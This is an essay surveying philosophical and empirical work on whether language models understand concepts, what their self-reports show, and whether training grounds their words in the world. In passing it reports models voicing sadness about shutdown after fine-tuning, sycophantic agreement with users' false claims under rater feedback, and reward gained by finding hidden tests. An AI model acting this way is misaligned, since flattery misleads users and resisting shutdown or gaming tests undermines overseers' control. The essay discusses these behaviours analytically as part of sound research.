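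The best-known example from Mancoridis and colleagues can support either side. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. They think no person would give that combination of answers. But a singer who notices her own wrong note grasps pitch better than one who doesn't, and GPT-4o's recognition is some evidence that it had the concept of rhyme and failed to use it when writing. Offering the bad line without fixing it first seems less human. Reasoning models can check a draft before they answer, though one such model, DeepSeek-R1, still failed to produce a correct example 39% of the time.

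### Saying that it understands

1. The model says that it understands, or that it doesn't.
2. Statements like this are usually good evidence about the speaker.
3. So the statement is probably true.

A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker is more likely to make it when the claim is true. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{says it understands} \mid \text{understands})}{P(\text{says it understands} \mid \text{does not})}$$

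If a model claimed to understand 80% of the time when it did and 20% of the time when it didn't, its claim would raise even odds that it understands to 4 to 1. But if its developer trained it on polite claims of understanding, and it now makes them 98% of the time whether or not it understands, the claim leaves the odds unchanged. A denial is just as uninformative from a model trained to say that it is only a program and understands nothing.

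*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) describes two ways training shapes what a model says about itself. The original training text is full of people reporting on their inner lives, so a base model will produce such reports whatever is going on inside it. Human feedback can then encourage or discourage these reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the same model can play a character who claims to be conscious and one who denies it.

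Most research here concerns consciousness and feelings, which a model might lack even if it understood pharmacology perfectly, but the evidence has the same problem. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracked models' statements about themselves through 66 saved versions from the original training and three stages of post-training. Removing the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant eliminated most of the trained self-description and made the models behave much more like base models. Whether a network has an ability shouldn't depend on that formatting, so the statements mostly reflect the character that the format calls up. The paper also points out that critics have mostly used this kind of contamination to dismiss models' claims of consciousness, although it undermines denials just as much.

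Others think that training hides something real. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which measures trained denial in 115 models, argues that introspection experiments have already shown that models can access some of their own states. That is true of a few narrow states, such as how likely an answer is to be right, but it doesn't show that untrained reports about experience would be accurate. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models from different families described their own processing in very similar terms when prompted to attend to it, and argues that this would be unlikely if each were only telling a fitting story. But these models learned from much the same text, which could also explain the similarity.

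Perez and Long propose to make self-reports informative by training models on questions about themselves that have known answers, such as what they can do and how likely they are to be right. If a model could then accurately answer new kinds of questions about itself, it might be consulting its internal states, and it might do the same for questions that nobody can check. The developer would also have to train the model to be truthful in general, limit what it could infer from outside information such as papers about AI, and filter out text and incentives that bias its reports. Perez and Long would then check whether the reports stayed consistent across contexts and between similar models, whether they held up against contrary evidence, and whether plausible internal states helped cause them. They aren't confident that the method would work.

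One later result makes the consistency checks less reassuring. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on claims of consciousness, and the models then also expressed sadness about being shut down and a wish for lasting memory, which the training text hadn't mentioned. Training a model to make one claim can therefore lead it to make related claims, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

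Evidence from inside the network is more promising. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, since a model that correctly calls itself a transformer may only be repeating what it learned in training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make decisions that followed a hidden preference, without training them to describe it. With enough training, models could report the preference accurately. The researchers then estimated which parts of each network contributed to the decisions and which to the reports. The overlap was significantly greater in models whose reports were accurate. This gives a way to check a report without relying on its content, but so far only for learned preferences in a restricted setting. *Agentic Large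 Language Models* describes current models as far from what Perez and Long had in mind.

Self-reports matter less as evidence of understanding than as evidence of pain. People often say they understand something and then fail an exam on it. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which language models showed no privileged access to their own understanding of language. If "understanding" means being able to explain and apply a concept, researchers can test it directly, and an accurate self-report would mainly save them time.

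### Evidence that could persuade both sides

Suppose researchers invent a drug, describe in the prompt how it thins the blood, and ask whether a patient taking it can have ibuprofen. No website mentions the drug, so a model can't have memorised the answer, and its response should count as evidence for sceptics and believers alike. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models in a similar way with invented rules of language. Across three families of rules, covering stories, double verbs and translation, models' outputs shifted in the direction that the meaning of the rules predicted. The translation tasks are the most persuasive because the models had to preserve particular relationships under tight constraints, so text that merely looked like the invented language wouldn't be enough. Models did worse on harder rules, and open models did worse than commercial ones. The paper concludes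 that the models form abstractions based on meaning, but accepts that outputs alone can't show how they do so, or whether a model that fails hasn't represented the rule or hasn't applied it.

Transfer is stronger evidence of understanding when the model's answers are also consistent. A model that understands the invented drug should give advice that fits its explanation, notice the danger in someone else's advice, and change its answer if the prompt says that the drug doesn't affect bleeding. The potemkin and systematicity experiments count against understanding because models passed one such test and failed a closely related one. Believers and sceptics should both accept this, and also that a model which kept passing would be hard to explain as a collection of unrelated tricks.

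If Block is right, even perfect behaviour doesn't show what mechanism produced it. Atkinson and colleagues' comparison could help if researchers applied it to defining a concept and using it. If largely separate parts of a network were used for the two tasks, potemkins would be unsurprising. If the same parts were used for both, researchers could predict which answers should change when they altered the internal state that seems to represent a drug's effect on bleeding, and then alter it. Advice about ibuprofen and aspirin should change together, along with the model's explanation, while advice about the drug's price should stay the same. If these predictions held, they would show that the model's answers depend on a shared representation of the risk. People could still dispute whether that representation is rich enough to count as understanding, and Block admits he can't say exactly what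 the necessary richness consists of.

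## Whether feedback makes a model's words about the world

Even if researchers found an internal state that drives all of a chatbot's advice about warfarin and bleeding, they would still have to explain what makes that state about bleeding. If it is about bleeding only because people interpret it that way, the chatbot's words have no more meaning of their own than letters that ants happen to trace in the sand. Philosophers disagree about whether training on human feedback can give the words meaning of their own.

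### A dictionary and an octopus

The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised the general problem in 1990, about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would look up one string of characters and find only more strings to look up. They could memorise every definition and still not know which word refers to horses. The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad called it, is how a system's symbols can mean something in themselves, and not just to the people who read them.

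Language models work with vectors, long lists of numbers that represent tokens in context. Training moves the vectors of words with similar uses closer together, so they are less arbitrary than the symbols in an old rule-based program. But a text-only model still receives nothing except text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) therefore restates Harnad's problem for vectors. The worry is that nothing seems to connect the particular numbers for "horse" to horses. This is more serious than the objection that vectors are "just numbers", which commits the redescription fallacy.

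The best-known version of this worry is a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never seen a coconut and doesn't know that "coconut" stands for anything. Bender and Koller expected it to fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible replies to such questions, so in their version the castaways might never notice the switch. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to have no meaning until a castaway reads them.

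Some of the confusion here comes from the word "grounding", which people use in several ways. A model's word for a football might be linked to images of footballs or to kicking movements (sensorimotor grounding), to other words (relational), to a database of facts (epistemic), or to what the other person in a conversation means by it (communicative). Each of these connects one representation to another. If nothing connects the image or the database entry to an actual football, the word isn't connected to one either. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding, the connection to the football itself, would solve the problem. They therefore reject Harnad's own solution of connecting symbols to sensory representations.

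Their preprint supports this with another thought experiment. Brain implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its representation of "coconut" would have rich links to the look and feel of coconuts. But the network would have learned only to continue recordings, just as a language model learns to continue text.

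### What makes a state about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their own answer on teleosemantics, a family of theories in which an internal state represents something partly because it has the function of carrying information about that thing. They set a causal condition and a selection condition.

The causal condition requires a state to carry information about the thing it represents. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But every effect carries information about its cause, and smoke by itself isn't about anything, so a system also has to use the information. Even then, the account doesn't allow for mistakes. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges sometimes respond when no edge is there, as in the Kanizsa illusion, where people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. If the cells represented whatever set them off, even these responses would be correct.

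The selection condition provides a standard of correctness. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. Similarly, evolution kept the edge cells because they carried information about edges, so a cell that fires without an edge has failed to perform its function. Learning can also establish functions in this way, within an individual's lifetime.

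A resemblance between a model's words and the world can't replace this history. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 some colour names with the numbers that screens use for those colours, and it then did well at giving the numbers for other colours. Its colour words therefore seem to have much the same structure as the colours. But almost any two sets of things can be mapped onto each other in some way, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a match in structure doesn't by itself make one thing about another.

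Text meets the causal condition indirectly. The world people write about leaves traces in how they write. "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them. A model that learns from such sentences is causally linked, through the writers, to what they wrote about. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk and think about it because they have learned about it from others.

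The selection condition is harder to meet, because training a base model rewards only the right next token. But if feedback comes from raters who compare answers for factual accuracy, success depends on facts outside the text. Training then keeps the states that help the model give true answers, and it keeps them because of the information they carry, so they acquire the function of carrying it.

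### A state for enriched uranium

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the selection condition with an imaginary run of DPO in which judges rank answers only by how true they are. With uranium as the subject, it might go like this:

1. Before the run, a pattern of activity, call it U, appears whenever the model processes text about enriched uranium. It exists because physicists enriched uranium, measured it and wrote about it.
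2. Someone asks how enriched uranium differs from natural uranium. One answer is that it contains a larger share of uranium-235, an isotope that splits easily in a reactor. Another is that it has plutonium mixed into it.
3. The judge picks the answer about uranium-235 because it is true.
4. DPO makes that answer more likely relative to the other one. U was helping to produce it, so the update strengthens the connections through which U did so.
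5. After many such comparisons, U is still there, partly because it helped the model say true things about enriched uranium.

U now has the function of carrying information about enriched uranium. If it becomes active when the text is about depleted uranium, and the model then claims a high share of uranium-235, U has misrepresented depleted uranium as enriched. A chatbot with this history is still talking about uranium even if it often gets the facts wrong.

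Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands uranium, knows what its words mean or has a mind. Edge cells represent edges without understanding anything, so a chatbot could refer to warfarin and still contradict itself about what the drug does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière changed their argument between the preprint of April 2023 and publication in February 2026. In the preprint, they relied mainly on RLHF, which they thought gave the model as a whole the function of producing true statements. They also suggested that examples in a prompt could set a temporary standard of success. In a revision from June 2025, they attributed the function to particular internal states and argued that training to predict text might sometimes be enough to establish it, without any feedback.

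Their evidence for this is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions in its internal activity for whether each square was empty, belonged to the current player or belonged to the opponent. When they flipped a square in that activity, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Tracking the board made the next move easier to predict, so training favoured internal states that tracked it. But Othello has strict rules and only a few things to track, unlike text about drugs.

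The abstract of the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), no longer mentions RLHF and states only that language models can meet both conditions. But in a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière still describe the argument from fine-tuning as their most straightforward and the argument from text prediction as more tentative.

### Identical networks with different histories

On this account, two identical networks can differ in whether they refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained chatbot. It would produce the same sentences about how to take warfarin, with the same probabilities, but the word "warfarin" in them wouldn't refer to the drug, because no process had selected the network's states. Even a little fine-tuning for accuracy would start to change that. Coelho Mollo and Millière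 accept this result, just as defenders of such theories usually accept that an exact copy of a person, formed by lightning striking a swamp, would at first have no thoughts about anything.

So an investigator could not establish whether a model's words refer to the world just by talking to it or looking inside its network. They would also need to know how the network was trained.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and isn't why language models are so impressive. He argued that it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether their words were about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive an output is and whether it has meaning are separate questions, since quite simple animals have meaningful internal states. This is a good reply, because feedback might add no ability and still change what counts as an error.

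A more awkward problem is that much of a network survives fine-tuning only because nothing disturbs it. In Lee, Bai and colleagues' experiment, the parts of GPT-2 that produce toxic language survived training against it, and that training clearly did not select for them. A uranium state could survive for the same reason if none of the comparisons involved uranium.

Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains in which the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy. That could make a chatbot's reference patchy: "warfarin" might refer to a drug while the name of some rarer drug doesn't. They could instead say that training selects for something more general, such as whatever helps the model recall what reliable sources say. This would cover many more words, but the function would then be to track reliable sources, and the words would be connected to the drug only through those sources.

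### What other rewards select for

Judges in real training rarely care only about truth. Applying the two conditions to other kinds of reward extends Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, and they might not accept all of the conclusions.

Suppose raters prefer answers that agree with the user. A user wrongly says that enriched uranium contains plutonium, the model agrees, and the rater approves. Training would then keep states that carry information about the user's opinion. That opinion is also part of the world, so these states could meet both conditions. But this training would reward the model for matching the user, so by its standard the flattering answer would not count as a mistake.

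Most raters reward both truth and persuasiveness. Suppose that in 90 of 100 comparisons they know the facts and choose the true answer, and in the other 10 they choose a persuasive false one. The rule "give true answers" explains 90 of the choices, but "give answers that raters accept" explains all 100. Philosophers have a similar puzzle about frogs, which snap at small pellets as well as flies. They ask whether the frog's visual system represents flies or small dark moving things.

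Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about finding one exact content are misguided, because a theory of representation is meant to explain how a system works. They also allow that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept, and "what a careful rater would accept" could be one of these. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, which is a clearer case than most, approval rose while correctness barely changed, so the training can't have selected mainly for truth.

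With an automatic checker, what the reward selects for depends on what is checked. Suppose a problem states that uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years and asks how much of a sample is left after 1,408 million years. The answer is a quarter, and it would still be a quarter if the problem said "substance X", so the reward selects for an ability to handle half-lives, not for information about uranium. If the problem left out the half-life, the model would have to supply it, and the reward would favour a state that carries a fact about uranium. Someone would still have to put the right answer in the key, because training with a wrong key selects for the error.

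Tests of computer programs have a closer link to the world, because the result of running the model's code depends on what a real computer does, not on what anyone believes. But the states that training keeps are then about the computer, or they may be about the tests if the model can earn the reward by finding the hidden tests.

The same reasoning applies to robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think the robot body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. In newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, training combines images, language and movement, so they think training preserves some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. On their view, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, but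 training on the results of the body's actions can contribute to reference.

When a model rewards its own answers, its outputs also set the standard for what counts as correct. If the most common of 64 answers earns the reward, training keeps states that make the samples agree, and a false answer about uranium is rewarded whenever it is the most common. Rewarding certainty has much the same effect. The model may become more accurate, but the reward didn't measure accuracy. It is therefore doubtful that this training gives the states a new function of tracking the world, though they would keep whatever reference they already had.

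A defender could answer that truth still plays a part. On many problems, wrong answers vary while right answers agree, so being right helps explain why an answer was common. This is plausible for competition mathematics but not for a misconception widely repeated online. Developers also do some selecting. If a team tries self-reward ten times and keeps the version that does best on questions with known answers, accuracy partly explains why that version's states were kept, although people supplied the answers.

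### Taking part in a practice

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), David Schlangen argues that grounding comes from speakers' shared norms rather than from inside a network. Speakers hold one another to public standards for getting things right, and they can dispute those standards. On this view, "uranium" refers to uranium because of how a community uses the word and corrects its misuse, so giving a model pictures as well as text wouldn't be enough to ground its words. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), Reto Gubelmann argues that the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to language models unless one starts from a questionable theory of meaning or of how the models work. He counts training on feedback as participation in the practice of using and correcting language.

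This approach handles flattery better than the selection account does. If a rater rewards the claim that enriched uranium contains plutonium, the claim is still wrong by the standards of people who use those words, regardless of what the training selected for.

It is less clear that feedback amounts to participation. Raters correct a model much as adults correct a child who calls a whale a fish, but the child can ask why, and later she corrects other people and has to answer for what she says. A policy can't dispute a reward model's score. Schlangen thinks only those with the right standing can properly take part, and it is hard to see how PPO could give a model that standing. A chatbot in use comes closer, because it can object to a user's mistake or withdraw a claim when the user shows it is false. But if it would have withdrawn a true claim just as readily, it wasn't responding to the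 user's reason.

### Borrowed meaning

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2025) argues that models avoid the problem without solving it, by using content that people have already connected to the world. On this view, the word "warfarin" in a chatbot's reply would mean the drug in roughly the same way as it does in a printed leaflet.

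Both sides accept that a text-only model is connected to the world through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this explains how the model's words got their meaning but doesn't show that they have none. The comparison with a leaflet is also imperfect, because a leaflet contains sentences that somebody wrote and meant, while a chatbot writes new ones, often expressing thoughts that no person has had.

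However, the comparison with testimony works better for a single word than for a whole language. Someone who has never seen uranium can draw on her experience of other metals when she reads that uranium is a heavy one. A text-only model has no such experience. Harnad's imaginary learner would also do much better with the Chinese dictionary if she already knew another language. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on people is a substantial difference from the biological case. Their account can allow for this difference because the selection condition requires only a history of keeping states for the information they carry, not direct experience.

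That may make reference too easy to achieve. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a fine-tuned model differs from a PID controller, a device that can keep an oven at a set temperature and that engineers also tune until it works well. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a state in the controller represents temperature, in the same minimal sense that an edge-detecting cell represents an edge. Anyone who finds that absurd will think meaning requires something more.

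### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them.

In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. What she said still seems false. So her intention determines what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation.

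Many other sentences can be used to make more than one claim. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if Sita is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a model has no intentions, nothing determines which of these claims it has made. They extend the argument to unambiguous words, because any sound or mark could have meant something else, and the speaker's intentions help determine which conventions apply. But speakers can't choose conventions freely. In Toronto, where a boot is something you wear, Sita can't say "There is something in the boot" and mean the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect her listeners to work that out.

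One reply is that a model can defer to other speakers, as people sometimes do. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind of bat it was about, and then reports that someone said it, her word "bat" means whatever the original speaker meant by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such cases are rare. Such cases are also a poor match for a model that writes a new sentence about a bat, because there is no original speaker whose intention could determine what "bat" means.

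The examples are convincing about people, but the claim that models lack the necessary intentions is easier to challenge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend it partly by arguing that models learn only from text and so have no information about the things that words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny this. An internal state might also do part of what an intention does. If researchers changed one internal state of a model writing a story about a bat, and the story went on to describe a wooden handle instead of wings, then something in the model would have determined which kind of bat the story was about.

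Such a state would still lack much of what Sita has, including an expectation that her listeners will recognise what she means. RLHF doesn't obviously supply this expectation, because it rewards answers that raters like, and a policy can learn to produce those without wanting anyone to understand it.

Whether a model's words are about the world matters less to a patient than the paper's title suggests. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs even if the model means nothing by them. A thermometer, for example, can show a patient that she has a fever without meaning anything by it.

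### What the frog has and the model lacks

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, replies to Coelho Mollo and Millière. He considers theirs the strongest available case that language models achieve reference, but thinks they look for grounding in the wrong place. A cat hunting a mouse tracks its position and speed without any language. A child has seen, heard and touched cats before she learns the word "cat", so the word attaches to a connection she already has. For Cojocariu, grounding is something organisms achieve through encounters that matter to them. Reference links those encounters to the public use of a word, and a language model learns only the public use.

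Cojocariu also argues that selection-based theories became credible by explaining animals. A frog that keeps striking at shadows goes hungry, so real flies affect which frogs survive. A model that is wrong about uranium faces no similar consequence. Its parameters change because a person preferred one text to another, so its selection history, in his words, "borrows its world-connection from human raters".

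This is a weakness in the argument from feedback, because when raters are wrong about uranium, training rewards the model for repeating their mistake. The objection applies less well to training that doesn't rely on raters. Whether a program runs or a robot's hand lifts a cup doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. To exclude systems trained in these ways, Cojocariu needs the stronger claim that only an organism's encounters with the world count.

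Uranium is a hard case for that claim. In Cojocariu's account, a person encounters a thing, labels it, and only later uses the label as a general concept. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never encountered it. If they refer to it through their experience of other things, Cojocariu has to explain how much of that experience is enough. If they don't refer to it, their words are no more about uranium than a chatbot's are.

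Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language. Coelho Mollo and Millière should agree, because their accidental copy of a chatbot would pass every test that the original passed. To judge grounding, they would examine how each network got its parameters, while Cojocariu would ask whether either had ever encountered the things it wrote about.
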